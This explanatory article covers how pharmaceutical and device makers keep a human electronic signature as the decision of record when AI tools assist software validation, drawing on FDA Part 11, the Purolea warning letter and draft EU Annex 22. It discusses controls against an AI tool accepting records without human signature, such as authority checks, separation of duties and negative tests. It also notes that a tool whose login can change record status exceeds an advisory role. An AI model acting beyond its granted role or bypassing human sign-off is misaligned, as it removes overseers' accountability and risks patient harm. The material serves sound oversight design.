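# Human Electronic Signatures as the Final Decision in AI-Assisted Software Validation

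## What is being decided, and who or what takes part

Makers of medicines and medical devices use software for much of their work, such as storing laboratory measurements for each batch, controlling oven temperatures and printing labels. A fault in any of these systems can harm a patient, so regulators require companies to validate them. Validation means producing documented evidence that a computer system consistently does what its intended use requires. For medicines, this requirement is part of the "good practice" rules on making, testing and studying drugs, which the industry calls GxP. Device makers have their own quality rules.

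The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described its approach to software validation in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which newer guidance supplements and has only partly replaced. The FDA defines verification as showing that the output of one development phase meets the requirements for that phase. Validation is the broader finding that the software meets its users' needs and can continue to meet them. Testing contributes to both but is rarely sufficient by itself, because most programs are too complex to test exhaustively. The FDA therefore treats validation largely as building a "level of confidence" from tests, inspections and analyses together. Someone has to judge how much confidence is enough for a given use, because a test cannot compute it.

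Every change to the system requires a new judgement. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, a change made after the product first shipped had introduced the defect. The figures are old and concern devices, not laboratory systems, but they show why a company has to revalidate a working system after upgrading it. The company analyses what the change could affect, then runs regression tests, which check that the parts it did not intend to change still work.

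### From requirement to release

The company first writes and approves requirements, which state what it relies on the system to do. One might be that nobody can release an out-of-limit laboratory result without a second person's review. Testers then write test scripts, each linked to a requirement. A script gives the starting conditions, the steps and the expected outcome in enough detail that another person, or a program, could repeat the test. Under the draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the European text on computerised systems in medicine manufacture, a test counts towards validation only if it traces to a requirement or specification. (PIC/S is the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, which works with the EU on common rules for inspection.) The European Commission published the draft for comment in July 2025, along with a new Annex 22 on AI, in its *Stakeholders’ Consultation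 on EudraLex Volume 4*. The consultation has closed, and a later trade article, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, still treats Annex 22 as a draft.

Running a script produces an executed result, which records the steps, what the system did, and the evidence, such as a log or a screenshot. When anything departs from what the script or plan predicted, the tester records a deviation. Someone then looks for the cause, rates the deviation's severity (commonly minor, major or critical) and decides what to do about it. A validation report gathers the results and deviations and states a conclusion, and an authorised person releases the system for use. PIC/S's draft lets a company go live with some criteria unmet, provided a documented assessment finds no effect on product quality, patient safety or data integrity and the report states the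 condition openly.

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), guidance for device makers, includes a sample record for a spreadsheet that a company built to graph its data on faulty product. The tester creates, reads, updates and deletes analyses, and everything works except that typing text into a numeric field produces an error, which is recorded as a deviation. The company adds a rule that allows only numbers in the field, repeats the test, and concludes that the spreadsheet is acceptable for its intended use. The record ends with the date July 9, 2025, and the name Jane Smith.

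The conclusion in that record depends on more than the list of passes above it. Someone also had to reason that an immediately visible error in a chart used only for monitoring does not stop the chart from serving its purpose. Accepting a test result, closing a deviation and releasing a version all depend on similar reasoning. They are validation decisions, which are judgements that change the status of validated software.

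### Where AI tools come in

Companies can now use AI tools at nearly all of these steps. A language model can draft test scripts from requirements, read the logs and screenshots from a test, propose a risk class for a deviation, and recommend accepting a result.

*Acceptance Test Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an industrial trial of Test Flow, a tool that turns plain-language scenarios into executable test scripts. The scripts were accurate and complete 60% of the time, rising to 92% with minor fixes or extra context. The trial did not involve medicines or devices, and its models are now well over a year old, so the percentages matter less than the requirement that a developer review every script before it was run.

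*Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation* (Amin, 2026) describes a pilot that added an AI module to a commercial validation platform and tested it on two projects. In one, a language model compared each requirement with the available tests and proposed three candidates. For a package of 180 requirements, experts accepted the top candidate in 63% of cases, edited it in 28% and rejected it in 9%. In the other project, a classifier rated deviations as minor, major or critical, and reviewers could accept, change or reject the rating. The reviewers' accuracy on 120 deviation records, measured against the consensus of quality staff, rose from 82% without the classifier to 90% with it. People closed the steps with electronic signatures, and the average validation cycle took 32% less time.

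These results come from a single author working on one platform with old, anonymised records in a sandbox, so they are weak evidence about live decisions. The 63% figure is the useful one because it means that more than a third of the links between requirements and tests would have differed from what the experts wanted if the module's first choices had gone straight into the file.

*Human in the Middle*, by Hullings and White, describes a second use, at the New York company Formation Bio. AI drafts assessments of what a system can do, plans for moving data into it, and risk assessments, and quality reviewers correct and approve each section. Hullings and White give no figures for how often the reviewers find something wrong. Neither account describes a tool that examines an executed test and recommends accepting it. Such a tool would differ little technically from one that rates deviations,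 but its output would bear much more directly on the decision.

### Verdict, advice and acceptance

Once a test engine and an AI tool both work on a file, three different things can appear beside the same test number, quite possibly all shown as the same green tick.

The test engine is rule-based software, not an AI model. It runs the tests and reports pass or fail, checking only whether the observed results match those expected in the script. The engine itself also needs validating, because the FDA counts tools that automate the testing of production and quality software as supporting software, though these tools often carry lower risk.

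The AI tool produces an advisory output, meaning analysis or a recommendation that cannot itself change a record's status. It can pick up things that no rule in the script covers, and it can be wrong about them. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, ranks what an agent does on a ten-level scale. Applying fixed rules is level 4, recommending something to a human who decides is level 5, and carrying out pre-approved actions is level 7. The framework recommends that companies place an agent on this scale by what it could plausibly reach through its credentials, tools and network connections if a control failed, as well as by what its workflow permits. By that standard, an AI tool that logs in with the right to change a record's status is more than an adviser, even if nobody has ever asked it to use that right.

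Acceptance changes a record's status so that other work can rely on it, and it commits the company. A pass is only the result of one run of one script, and a passing result can go unaccepted. An approver can also accept a failed test if the deviation shows that the fault was in the script and not in the system. A company can reserve acceptance for people, who give it by electronic signature. An identified individual makes this signature in a computer system, and it is legally equivalent to a handwritten one.

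The signed entry is then the decision of record, the one entry that counts as the organisation's decision. Everything else in the file is evidence or advice. "Decision of record" is a designer's term, and the word "decision" does not appear in 21 CFR Part 11, the US rule on electronic records and signatures. The closest term in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Part 11* (1997), is "approval", which it lists with review, responsibility and authorship as examples of what a signature can mean. A validation file may well hold signatures of all four kinds, so the company has to specify which one records the decision.

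### An invented example: 400 tests on a laboratory system

This example and its figures are invented. A medicine maker runs a laboratory system that stores the measurements on each batch. Once the system releases them, the people who decide about the batch may rely on them. The supplier issues a new version that affects the release function. The company plans 400 validation tests and runs them on a copy of the system before the upgrade goes live.

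A test engine runs the scripts, stores the logs and screenshots, and marks each result pass or fail. An AI tool reads the same evidence and writes a comment on each result, with a recommendation. A tester checks the file, raises deviations and prepares everything for the decision. An approver from quality decides and signs. In US drug manufacturing, this approver would belong to the quality unit, which the rules make responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, specifications and products.

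The engine computes 388 passes and 12 failures. Test 217, one of the passes, covers the requirement that nobody can release an out-of-limit measurement without a second person's review. The script enters a purity of 94.2% against a lower limit of 95.0% and tries to release it from an analyst's account. The system should hold the measurement, and at the end of the run the engine finds it marked "held", which matches the expected result. The record of test 217 is now marked "awaiting decision".

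The AI tool's comment adds that, according to the log, the measurement stood at "released" for two seconds before the system moved it to "held". The engine had no instruction to look for this. The tool attributes the brief "released" status to a display delay, proposes a minor deviation and recommends acceptance. The tester raises the deviation, attaches the log and sends the file on.

The approver opens the log and disagrees. Another system collects released measurements every second, so in two seconds it could have collected a purity figure that no second person had seen. The approver refuses the result and rates the deviation as major. The supplier traces the gap to a setting in the new version, the company corrects it, and the engine reruns test 217, this time with no gap in the log. The engine computes a pass, the AI tool recommends acceptance, and the tester files the new run beside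 the old one. The approver reads the second log, closes the deviation and signs, and the record moves to "accepted". The audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log of who did what to a record that users cannot edit, shows both the refusal and the signature.

The engine was right both times about the one thing it compared. The AI tool found the gap but misjudged it. With 399 other results waiting, a hurried approver might have relied on the pass and the recommendation and signed the first time, and the signature would have been valid. Psychologists call this lapse automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself.

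The approver's signature is the decision of record only if three conditions hold. First, there must be only one way to accept a result. Before any record moves to "accepted", the system makes an authority check, which confirms that this account may perform this action on this record now, and only a person's valid signature passes. Second, no single person or account can both produce a result and approve it. This separation of duties also applies to the engine and the AI tool, which each work through a service account, a login used by software rather than a person. Third, the company must be able to prove that the system has no auto-acceptance path, meaning a route by which a record can become accepted without a valid human signature. Examples include a bulk edit by an administrator and a timer that accepts any record nobody has objected to. The proof consists of negative tests, which attempt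 a forbidden action and pass only if the system refuses it. In one of them, the company logs in with the engine's own account and tries to accept test 217.

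## What the law requires of the person who signs

Nothing in 21 CFR Part 11, the US drug manufacturing rules or the draft European annex on AI expressly reserves acceptance of a software test result for a human. A company that makes the approver's signature the only way to accept test 217 relies on several texts with different legal force. Regulations are binding. Guidance describes how a regulator would like companies to meet a regulation, but a company may do it differently if it can defend the choice. Drafts are not binding. In a warning letter, the FDA tells one firm what it believes that firm did wrong.

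Much of what validation staff treat as compulsory is custom that no regulator asked for. A common example is a second signature on every executed test script. But once a company writes such a step into its own procedures, an inspector can cite the company for not following it.

### Which records Part 11 covers

Under the eCFR text, Part 11 is binding only for electronic records that a company submits to the FDA or must keep under another FDA regulation, known in the industry as the "predicate rule". Part 11 does not list which decisions need a signature. If a predicate rule calls for a signature, or a company chooses to use one on a covered record, Part 11 sets the conditions under which the FDA will treat an electronic signature as equivalent to a handwritten one.

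In the invented example, the laboratory system stores measurements that the drug manufacturing rules require the company to keep. Part 11 therefore applies to the system, and section 11.10(a) requires the company to validate it for accuracy, reliability and consistent intended performance. The section does not specify who must judge whether the validation succeeded.

It is less clear whether the 400 test records are Part 11 records. No rule specifically requires the company to keep an individual test record, such as the one for test 217. The company keeps these records to prove that it met the validation requirement, and section 11.1(e) allows the FDA to inspect the documentation that goes with a Part 11 system. The cautious course is to treat the test records as covered.

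In guidance from 2003, the FDA said it would interpret the scope of Part 11 narrowly and use discretion in enforcing several clauses, including the one on validation. It said it would keep enforcing the clauses on authority checks, signatures and accountability. The guidance did not change duties under the predicate rules, so a drug maker still has to show that its laboratory system works.

Section 11.10(j) requires a company to have and apply written policies that hold people "accountable and responsible" for actions they initiate with their electronic signatures. The stated purpose is to deter people from falsifying records and signatures. The section sets no standard of care for the signer. It does not require the approver to open the log, spend a minimum time on the file or understand what the AI tool did. An approver who signs 400 results in ten minutes is accountable for all 400, and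 every signature can still be valid.

Section 11.10(i) comes closer to requiring competence. The company must determine that people who use a signature system have the education, training and experience for their assigned tasks. An approver who could not interpret the log of test 217 would be a problem under that section, even if the signature were valid.

### Whether a person can authorise software to sign

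Part 11 defines an electronic signature as symbols "executed, adopted, or authorized by an individual" to stand in for a handwritten one. The word "authorized" seems to leave a loophole, because an approver could authorize signatures in advance. Suppose the approver goes home on Friday after giving the laboratory's validation platform a standing instruction to add their signature whenever the test engine computes a pass and the AI tool recommends acceptance. By Monday the platform has signed hundreds of records in the approver's name, including test 217 with its two-second gap.

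The wording gives that argument some support. "Authorized" is listed as an alternative to "executed", so presumably it covers something that "executed" does not. The eCFR definition of a handwritten signature also requires a "present intention to authenticate a writing", a phrase missing from the definition of an electronic signature. A company's lawyer could argue that the FDA left room for a signature that someone sets up in advance and a machine applies later.

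The grammar of the definition does not easily support this argument, though. Under the definition, the individual authorises a set of symbols to count as a signature, which a person does by picking an identification code and password and declaring the result to be a signature. Authorising future decisions about evidence that does not exist yet goes much further.

The operative sections make that step even harder. Section 11.100(a) makes each electronic signature unique to one individual and forbids anyone else to reuse it or take it over. The company might reply that software is not "anyone" but a tool, like a pen. That reply is weaker against Section 11.200(a)(2), which says that a signature not based on biometrics must "be used only by" its genuine owner, whatever the other user is. On Saturday night, the platform is using the signature while its owner is asleep. A neighbouring clause supports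 the same reading. Even within one unbroken session, a person must enter at least one personal component again for each signature after the first. A drafter who wanted to permit signing in advance would probably not have required a new act for every record.

Part 11 adopts the federal drug statute's definition of "person," which includes corporations and partnerships. It uses "persons" for the companies that run record systems and "individual" for whoever signs. If a corporation cannot be the individual behind a signature, the case for a language model is weaker. Section 11.100(b) also requires a company to verify the individual's identity before assigning a signature, and a model has no identity of that kind to verify.

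Finally, section 11.10 requires controls that keep a signer from readily disowning a signed record as not genuine. An approver who comes in on Monday to find a bad acceptance can obviously say in their defence, "I never saw it." A system that gives users that defence does the opposite of what the section requires.

The better reading is that a person cannot delegate signing to software. The FDA wrote these words in 1997, without AI agents in mind, and a company that relied on the looser reading would risk its validation file on the interpretation of one verb.

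This conclusion rules out software applying a person's signature, but not software changing a record's status without one. A quality manager could sign a procedure under which low-risk test results are accepted as soon as the engine computes a pass. The signature would apply only to the procedure, and the individual acceptances would be unsigned. Unless a predicate rule requires a signature on those records, the signature sections of Part 11 give no grounds for objecting. Whether such a procedure is wise depends on the risk, and the company would have to defend it on that basis.

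### The quality unit and the Purolea letter

For drug makers, the strongest requirement for a human decision comes from 21 CFR 211.22, which gives the quality unit the duty to approve or reject. Under paragraph (c), that duty extends to procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. The regulation is binding and much older than the tools discussed here. In April 2026 the FDA applied it to documents that an AI system had written.

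The FDA's warning letter of April 2, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), went to a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, that the agency had inspected in October 2025. Most of the letter concerns conventional manufacturing failings. The investigator saw insects and filth in the building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing their batch records. But one subsection is headed "Inappropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pharmaceutical Manufacturing".

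The firm had told investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used them to create drug product specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which are the approved instructions for making a product. The FDA cited the firm for violating section 211.22(c) because it had not reviewed the documents to make sure they were accurate and met the manufacturing rules. The FDA did not object to this use of AI in itself.

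The FDA also recorded a clear example of automation bias, which it called overreliance on AI. The firm had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process, which section 211.100 requires. When investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because it had never appeared in the AI agent's output.

The firm had by then stopped production. The FDA said that if the firm resumed and used AI in work under the manufacturing rules, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

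Drapeau (2026), in the trade column *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that the FDA gave inappropriate use of AI its own subsection, which anyone can check against the letter. Press coverage called the letter a first, though one report says earlier FDA letters had mentioned AI.

The letter discusses process validation, not software validation. Process validation shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The AI-written documents were instructions and specifications for making drugs. The letter does not mention test engines, deviations in software tests, Part 11 or electronic signatures, and the FDA did not prescribe how the quality unit should record that it had "reviewed and cleared" something. A warning letter also does not create a rule for other firms.

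Other drug makers will still read the letter closely, because the FDA based its condition on section 501(a)(2)(B) of the drug statute, which applies to all of them. Read literally, "any output or recommendations" would include the AI tool's advice to accept test 217, since validating a laboratory system is work under the manufacturing rules. Even then, the condition covers only the review of AI output, so a quality unit could clear all 400 of the tool's comments and still let the test engine move the records to "accepted". The letter is good authority for having a person check AI advice, but a company needs another reason to reserve the acceptance itself for a person.

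Drapeau goes further than the FDA's letter, arguing that a company cannot divide a signature between a person and a model, even though it can divide the work. That fits Part 11's accountability rule well, but it is Drapeau's inference, because the letter does not discuss signatures.

### What the FDA recommends for device software

The FDA's guidance for device makers on computer software assurance, the source of the spreadsheet example, is not binding. The FDA recommends that companies match the amount of testing and documentation to the risk that a software failure would pose. The record should state the software's intended use, the risk, what the company tested, what problems it found, whether the result is acceptable, and who did the work and when.

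Two FDA recommendations matter for AI-assisted validation. The agency prefers digital evidence that the software generates, such as system logs and audit trails, to paper copies and screenshots. A test engine's log is therefore good evidence, and a tester does not need to print it and initial each page. The FDA also expects review and approval by someone with signing authority only when appropriate, not on every record.

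The spreadsheet record, for a low-risk tool, has no separate approver. The guidance lets the company decide where an approving signature is worth having and does not require a quality signature on every test. Part 11 still applies where a device regulation requires a record or signature and the company keeps it electronically. The guidance does not address cases where an AI model has recommended the result.

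### What draft Annex 22 would add in Europe

European law requires medicine makers to follow good manufacturing practice, and a guide with chapters and annexes explains how. Inspectors judge factories by this guide, although it is not legislation. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the six-page draft on AI, would become part of it. Drapeau points out that companies that export to the EU must meet the European standard wherever they operate.

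The draft covers AI models in "critical" uses, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, it accepts only models that are static, meaning they stop learning before they go into use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes generative AI and large language models from its scope and adds that companies should not use them in critical applications. Companies may use them in non-critical applications if qualified and trained staff are always responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose, an arrangement the draft calls a human-in-the-loop.

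Drapeau acknowledges that factories already depend on people, who also vary, but explains why language models are still hard to fit into the draft's controls. PIC/S would require test data that played no part in training, but a company that buys access to a model trained on much of the web cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data. The draft also puts models under change control, but the supplier of a hosted model may alter it without telling anyone. The draft's confidence threshold, below which a model should consider returning "undecided", is of little use when a model can be fluent and wrong with no sign of doubt.

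The AI tool in the example may count as critical even though a person makes the final decision. The draft annex applies to critical uses, and clauses 3.3 and 10.5 regulate models that give an input to a decision made by a human operator, so the drafters evidently thought that such uses could be critical. If so, the approver's signature alone does not make a critical use non-critical. It would then be doubtful whether the annex allows a language model to comment on test 217, which checks whether the system can let an out-of-limit measurement through. The company could still argue that the tool's impact is indirect because it only advises, since the draft does not define "direct impact".

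The company might argue instead that a validation tool is not "used in the manufacturing" of medicines, since it works on a copy of the laboratory system before go-live. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the company would be uncomfortable defending it to an inspector if the tool had influenced the release of software that handles every batch.

### The trade in clauses 3.3 and 10.5

Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5, a company that has reduced its testing of a model because a person will make the decision should include the operator's responsibility in its description of the model's intended use. It should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process" and keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model, clause 10.5 may require someone to review or test every output.

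Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as a trade in which the company may test the model less but must document and monitor the reviewer as part of the process. Bhandari considers the reviewer's side harder, because most teams know much more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

In one of Bhandari's own cases, a European client had built an AI tool that read descriptions of manufacturing deviations and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved the classifications one at a time, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the results by site and found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site low or medium, though some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool gave low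 or medium ratings to descriptions that lacked familiar words such as "sterile". The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site on which it was not trained.

The case is a single consultant's account and gives no figures, but it is close to what a validation team would face. The client had a person approve every output, as clause 10.5 can require, but the fault was caught only when several months of results were compared. For the 400 tests, the equivalent would be to check how often the approver changes the AI tool's recommendation, and for which kinds of test, as well as whether each record has a signature.

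The draft does not define how far a company may cut its testing or how consistent a reviewer must be. A related clause, 4.3, would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company would need to know how well its people did the job before. Drapeau doubts that most organisations have ever measured this.

Drapeau reads the two clauses as an answer to the problem of generative AI, in which a company must prove more about the person when it can prove less about the model. The principle is attractive, but this reading goes too far because the clauses are in a draft annex that excludes generative AI from critical uses altogether. Under the present text, a company cannot use a language model for a critical decision, however closely it monitors the approver.

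### Where Annex 22 stands in December 2026

Annex 22 is still a draft, and the exclusion of generative AI is the part most likely to change. The consultation closed on October 7, 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group drafted the annex with PIC/S, reported about 1,300 comments in its notes of a February meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). Trade associations at the meeting asked for room to use generative AI even in critical applications, under a strong risk-based framework. The regulators answered that they had no position yet. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that many replies to the consultation had made a similar request and objected to a flat ban on any particular technology.

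EMA responded with a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. Experts presented evidence on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it privately on the second. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme centred on guardrails, meaning technical measures that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked how much human oversight a company still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether that oversight is enough to ensure accuracy and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

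The workshop has not yet led to a published change in the rules. EMA said it expected a report of the experts' contributions. In mid-August, Drapeau noted that the July 2025 exclusion was still the published position but predicted that it might not last. Drapeau reasoned that regulators would not spend two days on guardrails for a technology they did not intend to allow. That is plausible, but EMA has not committed to allowing it.

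In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI gave early 2027. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* summarises the inspectors' own plan, which is to hand the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. The two dates are consistent if publication follows the handover by a few months. On November 4, Bhandari still described the annex as a consultation draft. A company designing its process now can use the draft as a sign of inspectors' thinking, but should not cite it as a requirement.

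The current Annex 11, from 2011, shows how European regulators write a rule when they want to require a human signature. If a company records batch release in a computer system, the system should allow only a Qualified Person, the named expert who certifies medicines in the EU, to certify a batch, and that person should sign electronically. The provision covers releasing medicines, not accepting software test results, though a company could reasonably use the same design for those.

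### The EU AI Act and the contrast with banking

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement will rarely apply to a validation tool. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. Annex I includes the laws on medical devices but not those on making medicines, and checking software tests is not an Annex III purpose.

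One exception is that Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates people's performance at work. If a company accepted the trade-off in draft Annex 22 and used an AI system to score how consistently its approvers review, the scoring system might be high-risk even though the validation tool was not. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), a vendor's analysis, gives December 2, 2027, as the latest start for the high-risk rules on Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for Annex I products.

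US bank regulators give less direction than the FDA. From 2011, their main supervisory guidance on checking models was SR 11-7. In April 2026 a new letter, SR 26-2, replaced most of it and left generative and agentic AI to banks' own controls. A bank therefore has to decide for itself who may accept an AI tool's work. A drug maker at least has a regulation that names the responsible unit, and an FDA warning letter that applies it to AI.

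The table sets out the duties by source and by how far each binds a company in December 2026.

| Duty | Source | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Validate systems that hold required electronic records | 21 CFR 11.10(a) | Binding US regulation; the FDA uses discretion in enforcing it, but predicate rules still apply |
| Hold individuals accountable for actions under their signatures | 21 CFR 11.10(j) | Binding US regulation |
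| Keep each signature unique to one individual, for its owner's use only | 21 CFR 11.100(a) and 11.200(a)(2) | Binding US regulation |
| Have the quality unit approve or reject procedures and specifications | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Binding on US drug manufacturing |
| Have an authorised human in the quality unit clear AI output | Purolea warning letter | A condition for one firm if it resumes production; a strong hint to others |
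| Record software testing in proportion to risk, with a signed approval where appropriate | FDA guidance on computer software assurance | Non-binding guidance for device makers |
| Let only a Qualified Person certify a batch, by electronic signature | EU Annex 11 (2011), on batch release | Guidance that inspectors apply; does not cover software tests |
| Keep generative AI out of critical uses | Draft Annex 22, scope | Draft; may change before publication |
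| Monitor and record human review after reduced model testing | Draft Annex 22, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 | Draft |
| Design high-risk AI for human oversight | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding legislation with later start dates; rarely reaches validation tools |
| Sign every executed test | Company procedures | Custom, until the company's own procedure requires it |

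## Choosing which decisions need a signature

The law leaves most of this choice to the company. A separate signature on every result is the obvious cautious policy, but at five minutes each the 400 results in the example would take an approver more than 33 hours, much of it spent confirming that one number equals another. The company can instead sort its validation decisions before the tests run, by asking four questions about each kind of decision:

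1. What relies on it? A decision matters because of the work that people or other systems will do on the strength of it.
2. Can a fixed rule settle it? A rule is fixed if anyone who applied it to the same evidence, including a program, would get the same answer.
3. Has an authorised person approved that rule? The approval should cover the expected result and any tolerance, and it should come before the result exists.
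4. What happens if the decision is wrong? The company should consider how much harm would follow and whether anyone would notice in time to undo it.

If no fixed rule can settle a decision, a person should judge the evidence and sign for that item alone. If a rule exists but nobody has approved it, someone should approve it before the test runs. Once the rule is approved, the test engine can compute the verdict, and the approver can sign for many results at once. But if an error in a result would be serious and hard to notice, the approver should open the evidence and sign for that result individually, because the approved rule may test for the wrong thing.

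The third question matters more now that AI tools draft the rules. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose acceptance criteria, the conditions that software must meet. A reviewer compares the proposals, edits them and explicitly submits the final text, and the system records each step. Without a submission like this, the engine could apply a rule that no person had chosen.

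The FDA's guidance on the software that device makers use in production and quality management is a starting point for the fourth question, since its risk-based approach also covers AI tools. The final version gives companies more examples for telling "high process risk" from the rest, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2026) classes software that maintains temperature or humidity as high-risk, but not software that logs complaints or routes corrective actions.

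### Five decisions from the 400 tests

In this invented example, Test 112 checks a monthly workload report that should count 48 samples, and the engine finds 48. The approver can sign for this result as part of a set because an approved rule settles it, managers use the report to plan staffing, and someone would soon notice a wrong count. Test 217 also has an approved rule, but the test covers the control that keeps out-of-limit measurements from being used, so its result needs its own signature.

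Test 305 requires a clear warning when an analyst enters the wrong unit. The engine finds the warning text on the page and computes a pass, but in the screenshot a menu covers half of it. A person should look at the screenshot and sign, because it takes judgement to decide whether a busy analyst would notice the warning. The company could later approve a stricter rule, such as that nothing may overlap a warning, and let the engine apply it to the next version.

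The deviation in test 217 needs a risk class, which determines how much investigation follows. A fixed rule can set a minimum, such as "any fault in the release control is at least major". A person should sign for the rating because, above that minimum, it depends on knowledge that may not be in the file. The AI tool rated the two-second gap as minor because its log contained nothing about the other system that collects measurements every second.

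The AI tool then reports a coverage gap. Every test of the second-person rule releases a measurement from the screen, and none tries to do so through the interface that other programs use. No test has failed, so the engine has nothing to compute. A program can count requirements that have no test, but it cannot determine whether the existing tests are enough. Coverage gaps are easy to overlook because the version will go live with the gap if nobody acts. Someone should sign a decision to add a test or go without one, and give the reason.

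Only a person can approve the release of the version, because everything in the laboratory relies on it and the approver has to weigh the open deviations and gaps together. The engine can still apply fixed rules to block the release, for example while a major deviation is open.

The company also has to assess the AI tool that advises on these decisions. Burugupalli and colleagues score an agent by multiplying its level on their ten-level scale by three factors: how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard its workings are to inspect and how much it could affect patients. A tool that recommends is at level 5. If each factor takes its second-lowest value, 1.25, the score is 5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 9.8, which is moderate risk. If the tool's login could also change a record's status, the tool would move to level 7 and score about 13.7, which is high risk.

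The approver's review does not lower this starting score, because Burugupalli and colleagues treat human review as a control that the company must test. They chose the multipliers for illustration. With a narrower range, three of their four worked examples dropped a category, so the method is better for comparing two set-ups of the same tool than for grading either one on its own.

### What each arrangement guarantees

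Answering the four questions establishes who or what decides, but not how much assurance the company gets. Tan (2026) addresses the level of assurance for safety-critical engineering in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. Tan divides a workflow into units small enough for one arrangement to suit each, and keeps a record for every unit. The record states the requirement, any approved rule, how an output is accepted, what happens if it is not, and the evidence the arrangement depends on. AI may take part in a unit only when all of that evidence is in place.

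| Arrangement | What settles the output | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic admission | A fixed check on something an AI model made | Everything admitted satisfies the approved rule, if the checker is sound |
| Statistically calibrated admission | A threshold set from a sample with trusted answers | At a stated confidence, errors among admitted outputs stay below a limit and the check admits at least a stated share |
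| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person, who produces the decision | An identified person decided, and the file labels AI material as advice |
| Human adjudication of AI-made work | An authorised person, who accepts, revises or rejects an AI draft | No draft goes out without that person's recorded acceptance |
| Retained tool | An established program that always works the same way | No AI output has replaced the tool's output |
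| No AI | Usually people | No AI-made material contributed |

Tan does not rank these arrangements, because they offer different kinds of guarantee. A sound check guarantees something about each output. A signature guarantees only that someone with authority released the output, and Tan does not claim that this person was right.

The test engine in the example is a retained tool. Decisions about the screenshot, the coverage gap and the release need human judgement with AI advice. The risk class falls under adjudication if the AI tool drafts the rating and the approver accepts or changes it. Deterministic admission would suit, for example, an AI-written configuration file that a program can check line by line against approved settings.

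To assign an arrangement, Tan first asks whether an established tool already does the job well enough that AI would add nothing. If so, the tool stays. If AI cannot usefully contribute or is not allowed to, the unit is done without it. If AI can help but is not allowed to produce the final output, a person decides with its advice. If AI is allowed to produce the output, Tan looks for a sound check, then for a calibrated one, and assigns the output to a person if there is neither. Only checks that already exist count.

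Even when a check is sound, its rule may not capture the requirement, and Tan insists that approving the rule does not prove that it does. In test 217, the engine correctly applied a rule about the final status and so missed the two-second release. If the company rewrites the rule, Tan would treat it as a new version and re-evaluate every check that depends on it.

A project of this size probably has too few tests to show by statistical calibration that an AI tool can accept screenshots by itself. If a tool's true error rate among the results it accepts is *e*, the chance that *k* independent acceptances are all correct is (1 − *e*) to the power *k*. To be 95% confident that the error rate is at most 1%, the company needs 299 acceptances that experts have checked without finding an error. For 0.1% it needs 2,995. The company has only 400 tests in total, and Tan requires a new calibration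 after any material change to the model or to the kind of case. Agreement from a second AI tool is no substitute, because language models' errors are substantially correlated, according to evidence Tan cites from more than 350 models.

### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on a computer analysis of a wing spar, the beam that runs along the inside of a wing. Of the workflow's 17 units, one used deterministic admission, six used retained tools, four had a person adjudicate AI drafts, and six had a person decide with AI advice. Tan fixed the criteria and tools before the run.

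Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that draws the part, and a separate checking program measured the resulting shape. Tan had first tested this checker on 15 deliberately spoiled versions of a correct part, including one with a hole moved by a millimetre, and it had rejected them all. Claude's program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. Tan acknowledges that one success does not show how reliable the model is, so the assurance comes from the checker.

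At the highest load, the calculated stress in the spar's flange was 246.5 megapascals, well below the limit of 469. But the approved criteria also required the figure to have converged, meaning it should change by no more than 5% when the computer divides the part into smaller pieces. It had risen from 182.6, a change of 25.9%. The evaluating program therefore withheld a pass on all four stress criteria, and Tan referred them to engineering judgement. The buckling results met both their limit and the convergence rule, so they passed.

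The approved rule had a gap much like the one in test 217. Tan had expected misleading stress peaks where the spar was clamped and excluded that area, but another peak appeared at the opposite end. Tan recorded this as a limitation of the rule and did not change the criterion after seeing the result.

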